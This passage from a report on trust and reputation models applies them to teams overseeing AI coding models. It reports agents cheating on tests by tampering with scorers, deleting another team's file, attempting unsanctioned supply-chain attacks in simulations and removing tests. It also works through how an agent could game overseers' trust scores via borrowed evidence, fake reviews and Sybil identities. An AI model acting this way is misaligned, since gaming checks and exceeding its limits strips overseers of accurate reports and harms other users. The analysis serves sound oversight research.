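mean = 0.5 + 0.82 × (0.885 − 0.5) = 0.816,

standard deviation = 0.289 + 0.82 × (0.044 − 0.289) = 0.088.

Only one beta curve has this mean and standard deviation. Its two parameters add up to mean × (1 − mean) / variance − 1, which is about 18.6. Subtracting the prior's two outcomes leaves 14.1 successes and 2.4 failures, which the overseer adds to its own counts. The table shows how the same report from witnesses with different histories affects the team's payment score, which is 0.80 without the report.

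| Outcomes after the witness's earlier reports in this bin | Accuracy | What the report counts as | Payment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.9 successes, 0.4 failures | 0.79 |
| 14 good in 20 | 0.11 | 0.4 successes, 0.2 failures | 0.79 |
| 18 good in 20 | 0.82 | 14.1 successes, 2.4 failures | 0.83 |
| Enough to establish full accuracy | 1.00 | 45 successes, 5 failures | 0.88 |

A witness that overpraised earlier models loses almost all its influence, whether it was lying or just had low standards. An untested witness has little influence to begin with. The method also limits how much influence a witness can gain by exaggerating the length of its record. If the witness with an accuracy of 0.82 reported 4,500 sound changes in 5,000, a hundred times as many as before, its report would count as about 44 outcomes, less than three times its previous weight.

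In the first two rows, a favourable report slightly lowers the payment score, because shrinking pulls the report towards 0.5, which is below the team's own estimate. Jøsang and Ismail's discounting avoids this by keeping the reported ratio of successes to failures. For a team deciding how much to review, underrating favourable reports is a fairly safe error. But shrinking also weakens warnings, because it moves a report of 5 sound changes in 50 up towards 0.5.

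Bin width is another trade-off. The bin from 0.8 to 1 treats a model at 0.82 and one at 0.99 as the same, although the first produces 18 times as many faults. Bins of width 0.05 would separate them, but testing witnesses would take longer. A witness whose top-bin reports were all followed by good outcomes needs 10 such reports to reach an accuracy of 0.9 with the wide bin, and 44 with the narrow one.

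Teacy and colleagues tested the method in a simulated market with 101 providers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A consumer with no experience of the providers estimated all these rates from the reports of 20 witnesses. Accurate witnesses reported their true counts, noisy ones added random error, and liars reversed their scores, so that 0.9 became 0.1. Either all, half or none of the witnesses were accurate, and each result was an average over 50 runs. Teacy and colleagues compared the method with a version of the Beta Reputation System that ignores reports far from the average.

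In the markets with liars, TRAVOS's average error was never larger than the Beta system's. It also fell as the consumer gained experience with each witness, while the Beta system's error stayed constant because that system does not learn which witnesses are reliable. A consumer who guessed 0.5 for every provider would have an average error of 0.25. Both systems did better than that when half the witnesses lied and worse when all 20 did, though TRAVOS's error was then the smaller of the two. The Beta system was slightly more accurate only when every witness was noisy and the consumer had fewer than ten past dealings with each.

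Another experiment is more worrying for an overseer with a short record. The consumer now had some direct experience of the providers and ten past dealings with each witness, and half the witnesses lied. For a while, adding the witnesses' reports made the consumer's estimates worse than those based on direct experience alone. The problem disappeared when the consumer had 20 past dealings with each witness.

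The simulation also suits TRAVOS because the providers' average success rate was 0.5, the value towards which TRAVOS shrinks doubtful reports. Coding models that a company would consider using probably succeed much more often. An overseer could adapt the method by shrinking towards a realistic base rate, such as 0.9, but it would need evidence for that rate.

### EigenTrust and opinions about opinions

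TRAVOS requires the overseer to test every witness itself. With the EigenTrust algorithm, the overseer can trust witnesses it has never dealt with, based on other participants' opinions of them. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina presented the algorithm in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where some peers (participants) passed off fake or damaged files as real ones.

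Each peer *i* first calculates a local score for every peer *j* that has sent it files, by subtracting the number of unsatisfactory downloads from the number of satisfactory ones. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total. The result, *c*ᵢⱼ, is the share of its trust that *i* gives to *j*. Because each peer's shares add up to 1, no peer can gain influence by giving enormous scores.

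The algorithm then combines these opinions, weighting each peer's opinion by that peer's global score. Since the global scores depend on one another, the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. In each round, peer *j*'s new score is the sum over all peers *i* of *c*ᵢⱼ × *t*ᵢ, where *t*ᵢ is the current score of peer *i*. The final scores are the principal eigenvector of the matrix of local scores, which explains the name. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

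The basic version has a serious flaw. Suppose a company runs four AI agents that check one another's work. Agent A gives 80% of its trust to B and 20% to C. B gives all its trust to A, while C and D give all theirs to each other. In every round some trust passes from A to C, and none ever returns. Eventually C and D hold all of it, although the only trust they receive from outside the pair is A's 20%.

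Pre-trusted peers fix this. The designers choose a few peers that they have independent reason to trust, and reserve a fraction *a* of all trust for them in every round:

new score of *j* = (1 − *a*) × (sum of *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ) + *a* × *p*ⱼ.

Here *p*ⱼ is peer *j*'s share of the reserved trust, which is zero for ordinary peers. If A is the only pre-trusted agent and *a* is 0.2, the scores settle at 0.41 for A, 0.26 for B, 0.18 for C and 0.15 for D. C and D together still hold a third of the trust, all of which comes from A's positive rating of C. Without that rating they would have none, however highly they rated each other.

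Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network with 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and a varying number of malicious peers that always sent fake files and praised one another. When malicious peers made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake without the algorithm and about 10% with it. Some of that 10% came from honest peers, who sent a fake file by mistake 5% of the time. The result depends on the pre-trusted peers, because without them a malicious peer greatly increased its score by joining a group whose members praised one another.

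In AI oversight, the natural pre-trusted parties are human reviewers or agents whose work humans check closely. Choosing the wrong ones would do serious damage, because every other score derives from theirs. EigenTrust also assumes that peers who provide good files give honest ratings, an assumption that Buchegger and Le Boudec reject.

EigenTrust's scores show only how agents compare with one another, so four excellent agents and four mediocre ones could get identical scores. If the number of agents doubled, the average score would halve without any agent getting worse. The local scores also don't distinguish an agent with a bad record from one with no record, since both get zero. EigenTrust can help a company choose an agent for a task, but it can't estimate how many of the agent's changes will contain faults.

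### Combining several kinds of evidence

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, present FIRE, which combines witness reports with other evidence. It uses four sources:

- the truster's direct experience;
- reports from witnesses, whom the truster finds through a chain of referrals;
- rules about roles, such as a rule that sellers usually deliver slightly lower quality than they promise;
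- references that the trustee collects from past partners and presents itself.

References take little time or effort to obtain, since the truster does not have to search for other evaluators. But they are biased, because a sensible trustee shows only its best ones. A developer's published test results are a close equivalent for AI models.

Each source produces a trust value between −1 and 1 and a reliability between 0 and 1. Reliability rises with the number of recent ratings and falls when the ratings disagree. With the default settings, one fresh rating gives a reliability of 0.5, two give 0.75 and five give 0.97, before any reduction for disagreement. FIRE then averages the trust values, weighting each source by its reliability times a coefficient. The coefficient is 2 for direct experience and for role rules, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references.

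Suppose the coding team has given the model two ratings, 1.0 and 0.2. The average is 0.6, and the disagreement between the ratings lowers its reliability from 0.75 to 0.6. All five witness ratings are 0.8, and all five references are 1.0. The weights are 1.2 for direct experience, 0.97 for witnesses and 0.48 for references, which gives a combined trust value of 0.75. The team's own ratings carry 45% of the total weight, although they are only two of the twelve.

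Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulation with 100 service providers, about half of them poor or erratic. Groups of 500 consumers used different trust models to choose providers, and a consumer could gain or lose up to 10 points in each transaction. By the tenth transaction, FIRE users were gaining 5.53 points on average, compared with 3.62 for users of SPORAS, an older system that collects everyone's ratings centrally. FIRE also used fewer ratings, about 3 per assessment after the first ten rounds, compared with more than 15 for SPORAS.

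The difference arose because the simulation gave consumers far from a provider worse service than those nearby, so a rating that was accurate for one consumer could mislead another. SPORAS treated all ratings alike, while FIRE was less affected because it gave more weight to the truster's own experience.

References had the largest effect early on. Consumers using only direct experience and witnesses gained 2.57 points by the tenth transaction, and those who also used references gained 5.89. Huynh and colleagues assumed that everybody reported honestly and left dishonest reports for later work, so their results show how useful references can be when they are genuine. A developer that chooses its own benchmarks has more opportunity to make its model look good than the simulated providers had.

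### When honest feedback is misleading

Reports can mislead even if they are all true. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 rare coin auctions held on eBay in 2002. Buyers left a comment after 68% of the sales, and 99% of their comments were positive. But Dellarocas and Wood estimate that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, while 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied.

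The estimate uses missing comments as well as posted ones. Each side could leave a positive, neutral or negative comment, or none. Dellarocas and Wood sorted the auctions into 25 patterns by what each side did and who commented first. They then calculated which mix of private experiences and which reporting habits would best explain how often each pattern occurred. Mildly dissatisfied traders were less likely to comment than satisfied ones, while very dissatisfied traders were more willing to comment.

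Fear of retaliation was one reason traders stayed silent. When the buyer commented first, the seller responded with a negative comment 24% of the time if the buyer's comment was negative, but less than 0.1% of the time if it was positive. Part of this gap may reflect disputes in which both sides had a genuine complaint, but according to the statistical model, a negative comment also made the other trader more likely to post one in return.

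Similar silence from dissatisfied users could badly distort user ratings of an AI model. Suppose 200 people use the coding model, and 160 get a sound result. If 80% of the satisfied users leave a rating but only 10% of the dissatisfied ones do, the model receives 128 positive ratings and 4 negative ones. The reported success rate is then 97%, when the true rate is 80%. If the true rate were 90%, the reported rate would be 98.6%, so halving the number of faults would barely change the ratings. Collecting more ratings in the same way would make the overseer more confident without correcting the error.

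Dellarocas and Wood recommend publishing the number of transactions that received no feedback. With that number, the overseer in the example would know that 68 of the 200 users gave no feedback. The success rate would be 64% if all of them were dissatisfied and 98% if all were satisfied. This wide range reflects what the overseer doesn't know, and a follow-up survey of a few silent users would narrow it.

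Ratings can also drift upwards over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) examined an online labour market where employers rate freelance workers. The share of workers who received a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Better work explains some of this rise. To find out how much, they trained a model to predict star ratings from employers' early written comments, then applied it to later comments. The comments became more favourable, but more than half of the increase in ratings was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

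The platform also asked employers for private feedback, which neither the worker nor future employers could see. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% still gave at least four stars in public. After ten months the platform began to publish private feedback as averages over several employers, so workers usually could not tell who had said what. The private ratings began to rise immediately, although the tone of written comments changed little. Since anonymity protected employers from retaliation, Filippas and colleagues conclude that many did not want to damage a worker's prospects. As high ratings become normal, a moderate rating harms a worker more, and employers become less willing to give one.

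Once ratings have inflated, they no longer separate sellers very well. Filippas and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Nosko and Tadelis in which the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback, and even the seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%.

Some of these pressures should be weaker for AI models. A coding model can't retaliate against a reviewer, and few users will worry about hurting its career. But people may still hesitate to report a fault in work they approved, or to criticise a model their manager chose. Even without these pressures, a user who fixes a small mistake and carries on has little reason to report it.

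### Who can be a witness to an AI model

Several kinds of witness could add to the coding team's record, and each has seen the model under different conditions.

| Witness | What it can contribute | Why its report may not apply to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Many outcomes from real work | Few report, and some faults appear only later |
| Outside evaluators | Known tasks and a consistent standard | Test tasks and instructions differ from the team's |
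| Other firms | Long records of similar work | They have different code, tools and ideas of what counts as a fault |
| The developer | Detailed results for each version | It chooses which results to publish |

An AI model meets the common behaviour condition better than a human seller in one respect, because the same version given the same instructions and input should normally perform equally well for any customer. But customers rarely give it the same instructions and input, so FIRE's simulation, where quality depended on the consumer's location, matches this case more closely than a market where sellers favour some customers.

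Witnesses also define success differently. A firm that counts reverts and a firm that counts later fixes could both report truthfully and still disagree about which agent to trust, as Codex's opposite rankings on those two measures suggest. The coding team should ask witnesses for separate counts by type of task, the model version, the instructions, the definition of a fault, and the number of changes nobody checked.

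TRAVOS can correct for a witness whose standards differ from the team's, because it checks only whether the witness's reports predict the team's own outcomes. However, it needs a history of reports about different agents. The simulated consumer had 101 providers, whereas a software team may have used three coding models in two years. If the team observed 20 outcomes from each, TRAVOS would count 60 tests of the witness, although the witness had given only three opinions. Even if all three were correct, the 95% lower bound on the witness's accuracy would be just 0.47. Waiting for more outcomes from the current model would not help, because by the time the team has enough to test the witness, it no longer needs the witness's report.

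Unlike a marketplace buyer, the team can repeat the witness's work. It can ask the other firm for 30 of its tasks, run the same version of the model on them with the team's own instructions and tools, and have its own reviewers judge the results. If the firm reported 28 successes and the team finds 22, the firm's figure is probably too high for the team's circumstances. If the two results agree, the firm's standards and set-up are probably similar enough for its report to be useful, at least for tasks of that kind. Reviewing 30 changes takes about 15 hours, just over half of the team's weekly review time, but the team could also use the comparison to interpret the firm's later reports.

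## Rating a model with little or no record

Suppose the coding model's developer is about to replace it with a new version. The team has reviewed 60 changes by the old version and none by the new one. With a flat prior, the new version's trust score is 0.5, although nobody on the team expects half of its changes to be faulty. This is an example of the cold-start problem, in which overseers hesitate to rely on a model with no record, but the model can't build a record until someone uses it.

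Every starting score has a drawback. If newcomers start at 0.90, a model whose score has fallen to 0.80 gains by returning under a new name, which is known in the trust literature as whitewashing. If newcomers start at 0.5 and the team always uses the model with the highest score, a new model that gets 97% of changes right will never get work, because the old one already has 0.935. A team that tries newcomers but requires a score of 0.90 before relaxing its checks would need to see eight sound changes in a row, or 18 changes if one is faulty.

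### Why newcomers pay dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick asked how much cooperation can survive when anyone can get a new identity for free. In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a share α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what an identity has done, but not who is behind it.

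When identities are permanent, players can easily sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperating with everybody else. This threat doesn't work when new identities are free, because a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating for ever as soon as anybody cheats. That would deter cheating in theory, but one vandal or one wrong keystroke would end cooperation for the whole community.

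What works better is to make newcomers pay dues. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player cheats with probability *q*. To see how large *q* must be, ignore mistakes and assume a very large population. Cheating another established player gains one extra unit now. In the next round, if the cheat is still playing (probability 1 − α), it is a newcomer again. It then meets an established player with probability 1 − α and loses 2*q* on average. It also gives up an established player's chance α of meeting a newcomer and gaining *q*. These losses add up to *q*(2 − α), so cheating doesn't pay if

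(1 − α)(2 − α)*q* ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the players leave each round, *q* must be about 0.585. The community then loses 0.53 units per newcomer to the dues, out of the about 10 units that a player could otherwise expect to earn in a lifetime.

A good record has to be worth more than a fresh start, or cheats will abandon their bad records and return under new identities. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better than one based on this transfer when the population is large and mistakes are rare but never absent. Some distrust of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable when identities are easy to replace.

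The proof also implies that starting newcomers on low-stakes dealings is less efficient than dues, since the newcomer loses and nobody gains. A supervised trial of a new AI model can still be useful, because it would help the coding team find out how good the new version is. The proof leaves out this benefit because it assumes that all players are equally capable and that reputation serves only to deter cheating.

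A developer can rename a model as easily as a seller can open a new account, so a version name is an easily replaced pseudonym. The developer usually also has a legal identity, contracts and other customers, which are much harder to replace. The team can therefore keep a record for the developer as well as for each version, and give a new version a lower starting score if earlier ones fell short of the developer's claims. An overseer choosing among anonymous agents on an open marketplace has no such record, so it has more reason to treat newcomers less favorably until they build a good one.

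The burden also falls on the coding team rather than the newcomer. In Friedman and Resnick's model, established players collect the dues, but here the dues are extra review, which the team does itself. Reviewing all 200 changes in the new version's first week would take 100 hours, 75 more than the team has. The extra review deters a developer from releasing poor versions only if the developer bears some of the burden, for instance by charging nothing during the trial.

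### Fees and certificates

An entry fee could replace dues, because a cheat would have to pay again for each new identity, but the amount is hard to set. Friedman and Resnick consider a community where a unit of money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones. A fee that deters the rich would have to exceed 100 units, while a poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from taking part. AI developers differ in wealth at least as much, so a fee large enough to matter to the biggest companies would shut out a small open-source project. A bond, which the player forfeits after misbehaving, also needs a central authority to judge what counts as misbehaviour.

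Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which an intermediary checks each player's true identity and certifies one identifier per community. A cryptographic method prevents the intermediary from learning which identifier it has certified. A player who cheats can't get a second certificate, and other players refuse to cooperate with anyone who has none. Newcomers then don't have to accept worse treatment while they build a record, and players don't have to reveal their identities to each other.

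A limit of one certificate per model would not work, because developers have good reasons to release new versions. The certificate would have to identify the developer and link all versions of the model. The coding team could then see who is responsible for a new version, but would still not know how well that version writes code. References like those in FIRE do provide evidence of quality, but the developer chooses which ones to show.

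### Starting from similar models

A model without a record has visible features, such as its developer, size and price. *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013) describes agents that learn stereotypes linking partners' visible features to their later behaviour. An agent fits a regression to its past partners and uses the prediction for an unknown partner as the starting value in a probabilistic trust model. Agents can also share their stereotypes, and the method can help them detect bias in the opinions they receive.

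The less the members of a group differ, the more weight their average deserves. Kraishan's revert rates for five coding agents correspond to success rates from 0.855 to 0.939, with a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.031. TRAVOS's formula for fitting a beta distribution to a mean and standard deviation gives a prior equivalent to about 100 outcomes, 89 of them successes. A sixth agent would start at 0.89, with a 95% lower bound of 0.83. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the prior would be equivalent to only about 24 outcomes.

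Five agents are too few to measure the spread well, and these figures describe agents from before August 2025. The choice of group also matters. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Stereotypes* examines when stereotypes help buyers choose a seller. If overseers start rewarding a trait that anyone can copy, such as a name or a self-description, poor models will acquire it too, and it will stop predicting reliability.

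### A supervised trial

During a trial, the team reviews everything the new version does, or gives it only as much work as the team can review. Suppose the team wants to be 95% sure that at least 90% of the new version's changes are sound. Starting from a flat prior, it needs 28 reviews if all the changes are sound and 45 if one is faulty. A model whose changes are sound 95% of the time has only a 24% chance of making 28 sound changes in a row. If that model made its typical number of faults, the team would need about 100 reviews.

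At 50 reviews a week, that takes two weeks, and the team then waits another 30 days for late faults to appear. By then there may be another version. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026. A report on GPT-6.2 Astra by the security company Gray Swan is dated 17 November, seven weeks later.

The team could shorten the trial by starting from a group prior, or it could reduce the risk by letting the new version change only documentation at first. But 100 sound changes to documentation would reveal little about how the new version handles payments.

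### Test results as a prior

Outside tests can supply evidence before the team has reviewed anything. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes each new model's results on a set of safety tests. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data. One test gives agents ordinary tasks and measures how often they cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

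| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These results suggest that the developer's name is a poor basis for a group prior, at least for cheating, since the cheating rates of Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

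The figures are also less precise than they look. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. If this is a 95% interval, the result is about as precise as one from 140 independent runs. That is more than twice the coding team's 60 reviews, but the test measures cheating rather than the faulty changes the team counts. An agent that never cheats can still misunderstand how refunds work. The team could use the test as a prior for how often the model cheats, but it would need other evidence to estimate how often the model's changes are sound.

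Even results on cheating may not carry over from one kind of task to another. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five leading models cheated in an earlier AISI test on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which an AI simulated the whole environment, so no real attack could take place. With its protective filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. The new version may be better behaved, or Gray Swan's scenarios may be less likely to prompt cheating than a hacking exercise. An overseer who saw only one of these results could easily choose the wrong prior.

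The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's test of malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

The most useful test for the coding team would closely resemble its own work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) comes closer to this by planting detectable shortcuts in tasks from an established benchmark of terminal and coding work. A program can then count how often a model cheats, without relying on the judgement of a person or another AI.

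Many of the problems that users report would probably not show up in a model's cheating rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, the technical term for gaming a task's checks. Nobody has verified the reports, and the labels overlap with what Gray Swan calls cheating, which includes destructive actions such as deleting another team's file.

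The team should discount a test as it would any other witness report, and should also consider who ran it. Most publicly available safety data come from the developers themselves. Gray Swan pays for its public tests but also sells private ones to developers.

### Carrying a record over to a new version

Most new models an AI overseer rates are new versions of models it has already rated. The earlier version's record is too relevant to discard, but it describes a different model, so the overseer can count each old outcome as a fraction of a new one.

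Suppose another company's team has a longer record, with 950 sound changes in 1,000. If the team carries over 5% of that record, the new version starts with 47.5 successes in 50 outcomes. The table shows the effect of carrying over different fractions, including how long the team would take to notice if only 80% of the new version's changes were sound.

| Fraction carried over | Starting record | Starting score | 95% lower bound | Score after 40 sound changes in 50 | Reviews before the score falls below 0.90 |
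|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.79 | Starts below |
| 5% | 47.5 of 50 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 | About 17 |
| 20% | 190 of 200 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | About 92 |
| 100% | 950 of 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | About 492 |

At 50 reviews a week, a team that keeps the whole record would take almost ten weeks to bring the score below 0.90, while a team that keeps 5% of it would take two or three working days.

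This method also makes whitewashing less attractive. If 800 of a version's 1,000 changes were sound, its successor would inherit a record of 40 sound changes in 50 and start with a score of 0.79. Releasing a new version therefore reduces the weight of a bad record but hardly changes the score. The overseer has to know that the new model comes from the old one, which is another reason to keep a record for each developer.

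### Choosing the fraction

The right fraction depends on how much reliability usually changes between versions. Let *p* be the old success rate and σ the typical size of the change, measured as a standard deviation. If the old record has *n* outcomes, the uncertainty about the new version's rate has two parts. The old rate was never known exactly, which contributes a variance of about *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1), and the new version may differ from it, which adds σ². A beta curve with the same total variance is worth

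*p*(1 − *p*) / [σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1)] − 1

outcomes. With *p* = 0.95, *n* = 1,000 and σ = 0.03, this comes to 49. Carrying over 5% of a record of 1,000 therefore amounts to assuming that reliability typically changes by about three percentage points.

The formula also shows that carrying over a fixed fraction of an old record is a poor rule. With the same σ, a record of 100 outcomes should count as 34, or about a third of its length, while a record of 10,000 should count as only about 51. Carrying over 5% of the longer record would make it count as 500, about ten times too many. Once σ is known, the overseer can instead cap the number of outcomes that any old record contributes.

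### How much behaviour changes between versions

Three points may be too low an estimate of the typical change for some behaviours. Gray Swan's cheating rate fell by ten points between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If changes of that size are normal and the success rate is around 0.90, even an unlimited old record counts as no more than eight outcomes under the formula.

Stable behavior over several versions also doesn't guarantee that the next version will behave the same way. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined what models do with tests that sit alongside the code. In a Rust task, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 left out every test function, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. In a Python task, Claude Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. An overseer with thousands of observations of the three earlier Opus versions would have confidently made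 the wrong prediction about Opus 4.6.

A model's success rate can also stay the same between versions while many of its results change. Suppose a new version fails 30 tasks that the old version got right, and gets right 30 that the old one failed. The overall rate is the same, but the team now has 30 faults where it had learned not to expect them. Researchers call each of these new failures a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that predict which answers will flip and, as the title indicates, found none that works in general.

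The number of flips depends on how the overseer uses the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. When Gemini 3.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the regression rate was 4.8% with a simple prompt and 11.5% with one that made the model work through a rubric. The paper's suggested explanation is that a small change at any step of the rubric can alter the final judgement. A coding team with long, detailed instructions may therefore need to carry over less of the old model's record to the new one than a team with short instructions.

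An update can make some of a model's behaviour worse even when it improves accuracy, size or efficiency. *Alteron* (2026), a testing tool for text classifiers, flagged 16 behavioural regressions in 81 comparisons between versions. These classifiers are much simpler than a coding model, so the rate may be different for coding models.

None of these studies measures how much the share of code changes that are sound varies from one version to the next, which the coding team needs for σ. The team can get some evidence by giving the new version tasks that the old one has already done. Reviewing 50 of them would take a full week of its review time, although automatic tests could pick out the obvious failures first. If the new version fails many tasks that the old one passed, the team should carry over little or none of the old version's record. Ideally, it would repeat the exercise at every update,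 because a single change between versions is not enough to estimate σ.

### Borrowing evidence from other skills

A model can also have a long record with hardly any evidence about the work at hand. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang ask when an agent's record at one skill should count towards its score for another. They calculate agent *i*'s score for skill *k* as

τᵢₖ = Σ *W*ₖₗ *n*ᵢₗ *o*ᵢₗ / Σ *W*ₖₗ *n*ᵢₗ,

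where both sums run over all skills *l*. Here *n*ᵢₗ is the number of tasks the agent has done that use skill *l*, and *o*ᵢₗ is its average result on them. The coupling *W*ₖₗ is the weight that evidence about skill *l* gets in the score for skill *k*. A skill's own evidence always has a weight of 1.

In the coding team's record of the old version, 7 of 8 payment changes and 50 of 52 other changes were sound. With a coupling of 0, the other changes are ignored and the payment score is 7/8, or 0.875. With a coupling of 1, all changes count equally and the score is 57/60, or 0.95. With a coupling of 0.1, the other changes count as 5 successes in 5.2 outcomes, and the score is 12/13.2, or about 0.91.

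Xia and Wang first simulated 12 agents with four skills, divided into two groups of related skills. They measured regret, the gap between the true ability of the agent chosen for a task and that of the best agent available, averaged over skills. When the agents differed a lot and had done only one task per skill, regret was 0.176 with separate records and 0.107 with borrowing. Borrowing no longer helped when each agent had a long record at every skill, because separate records were then accurate enough. When the agents were very similar, a single overall score was sufficient.

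Borrowing between unrelated skills was slightly harmful. Xia and Wang avoided this by basing the coupling between two skills on how closely agents' results at them correlated. A coupling of about 0.1 captured nearly all the benefit.

The next experiment used real agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for things like payments, music and notes. The 14 agents combined different planning methods with older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and each had attempted the same 168 tasks. The best single agent succeeded on 48.8% of them. Choosing the best agent for each of the seven apps would have raised this to 54.2%, and choosing the best agent for each task would have raised it to 79.8%.

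Some of the 5.4-point gain is probably luck, because the same results were used both to pick the best agent for each app and to score it. With about 24 tasks per app, a success rate can easily be off by ten points, and the agent with the highest rate was probably lucky. The gains on a continuous score fit this explanation, because they were larger when there were fewer tasks per app. When Xia and Wang split the tasks by difficulty, leaving 9 to 12 per app, the gain was between 0.059 and 0.089. It was 0.041 with 24 tasks per app and 0.010 on a harder set with about 48. They attribute the differences to how strongly the skills were correlated, which also varied between these sets. Testing the chosen agents on fresh tasks would help separate the two explanations.

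### Exploiting borrowed evidence

The formula has a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Suppose an agent has done *B* tasks with a notes app, with an average result of *o*, and none with a phone app. If the coupling is β, its phone score is

β*Bo* / β*B* = *o*.

The coupling and the number of tasks cancel out, so one perfect notes task gives the agent a perfect phone score, however small the coupling. Xia and Wang added such an agent, which could not do phone tasks, to the AppWorld pool. It got all the phone work, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94.

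The coding team could make the same mistake without an attacker. If the team had reviewed only the documentation in its first sample, the formula would have given the model a score of 1.0 for security code instead of the 0.60 the team found.

Limiting how many notes tasks an agent may count doesn't help, since one is enough. Setting the coupling by correlation doesn't help either, because honest agents that are good with notes do tend to be good with phones. Of the defences Xia and Wang tried, only refusing to borrow for any agent that had never done a phone task stopped the attack. This brought regret back to 0.

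An attacker can get around this rule by attempting one phone task and failing it. With a coupling of 0.1, it then needs 64 perfect notes tasks to win the phone work again. After two or more failures, no number of notes tasks up to 64 was enough. But the score depends only on the ratio of notes tasks to failures, so about 128 notes tasks should be enough after two failures. An attacker also has no reason to fail more than once.

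A prior would also make the attack harder. If the formula included the beta score's two prior outcomes, one perfect notes task would give a phone score of only 0.52. To overtake an honest agent with 22 successes in 24 phone tasks and no borrowed evidence, the attacker would need 67 notes tasks. That is still feasible if notes tasks are easy to do or fake, so a prior alone is not a sufficient defence.

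Refusing to borrow also holds back honest newcomers. An agent with an excellent record in notes gets no credit for phone work until somebody gives it a phone task, which is the cold-start problem again. A supervised trial in the new skill would solve this, and a longer trial would give better protection. If the overseer required ten reviewed tasks before borrowing anything, an attacker that failed all ten would need about 640 notes tasks. The coding team reviews about four payment changes a week, so a trial of ten would take about two and a half weeks unless the team gave payment work priority.

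## Fake reviews and false identities

The attacker that won phone work because of its record on notes tasks still had to complete some of those tasks. Faking other parties' reports can take less effort. In the trust literature, ballot stuffing means adding false praise to raise a score, and bad-mouthing means adding false complaints to lower a rival's. The false reports may come from real people paid to write them, or from a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities and submits ratings through all of them.

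When scores are high, bad-mouthing takes far fewer false reports than ballot stuffing. Suppose an overseer requires a beta score of at least 0.90 and counts every report in full. At that threshold, it takes nine successes to offset one failure. A poor model with 48 sound changes in 60 scores 0.79 and needs 68 false reports of success to reach 0.90. A good model with 57 in 60 scores 0.935, and three false reports of failure bring it below 0.90.

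TRAVOS gives an untested witness little weight, but many untested witnesses together can still change a score. If ten new identities each report that none of the model's last 50 payment changes were sound, the coding team's payment score falls from 0.80 to 0.49. With a hundred, it falls to 0.30. Jøsang and Ismail's discounting gives no weight to witnesses with no record, so an attacker would first have to build a record for each identity.

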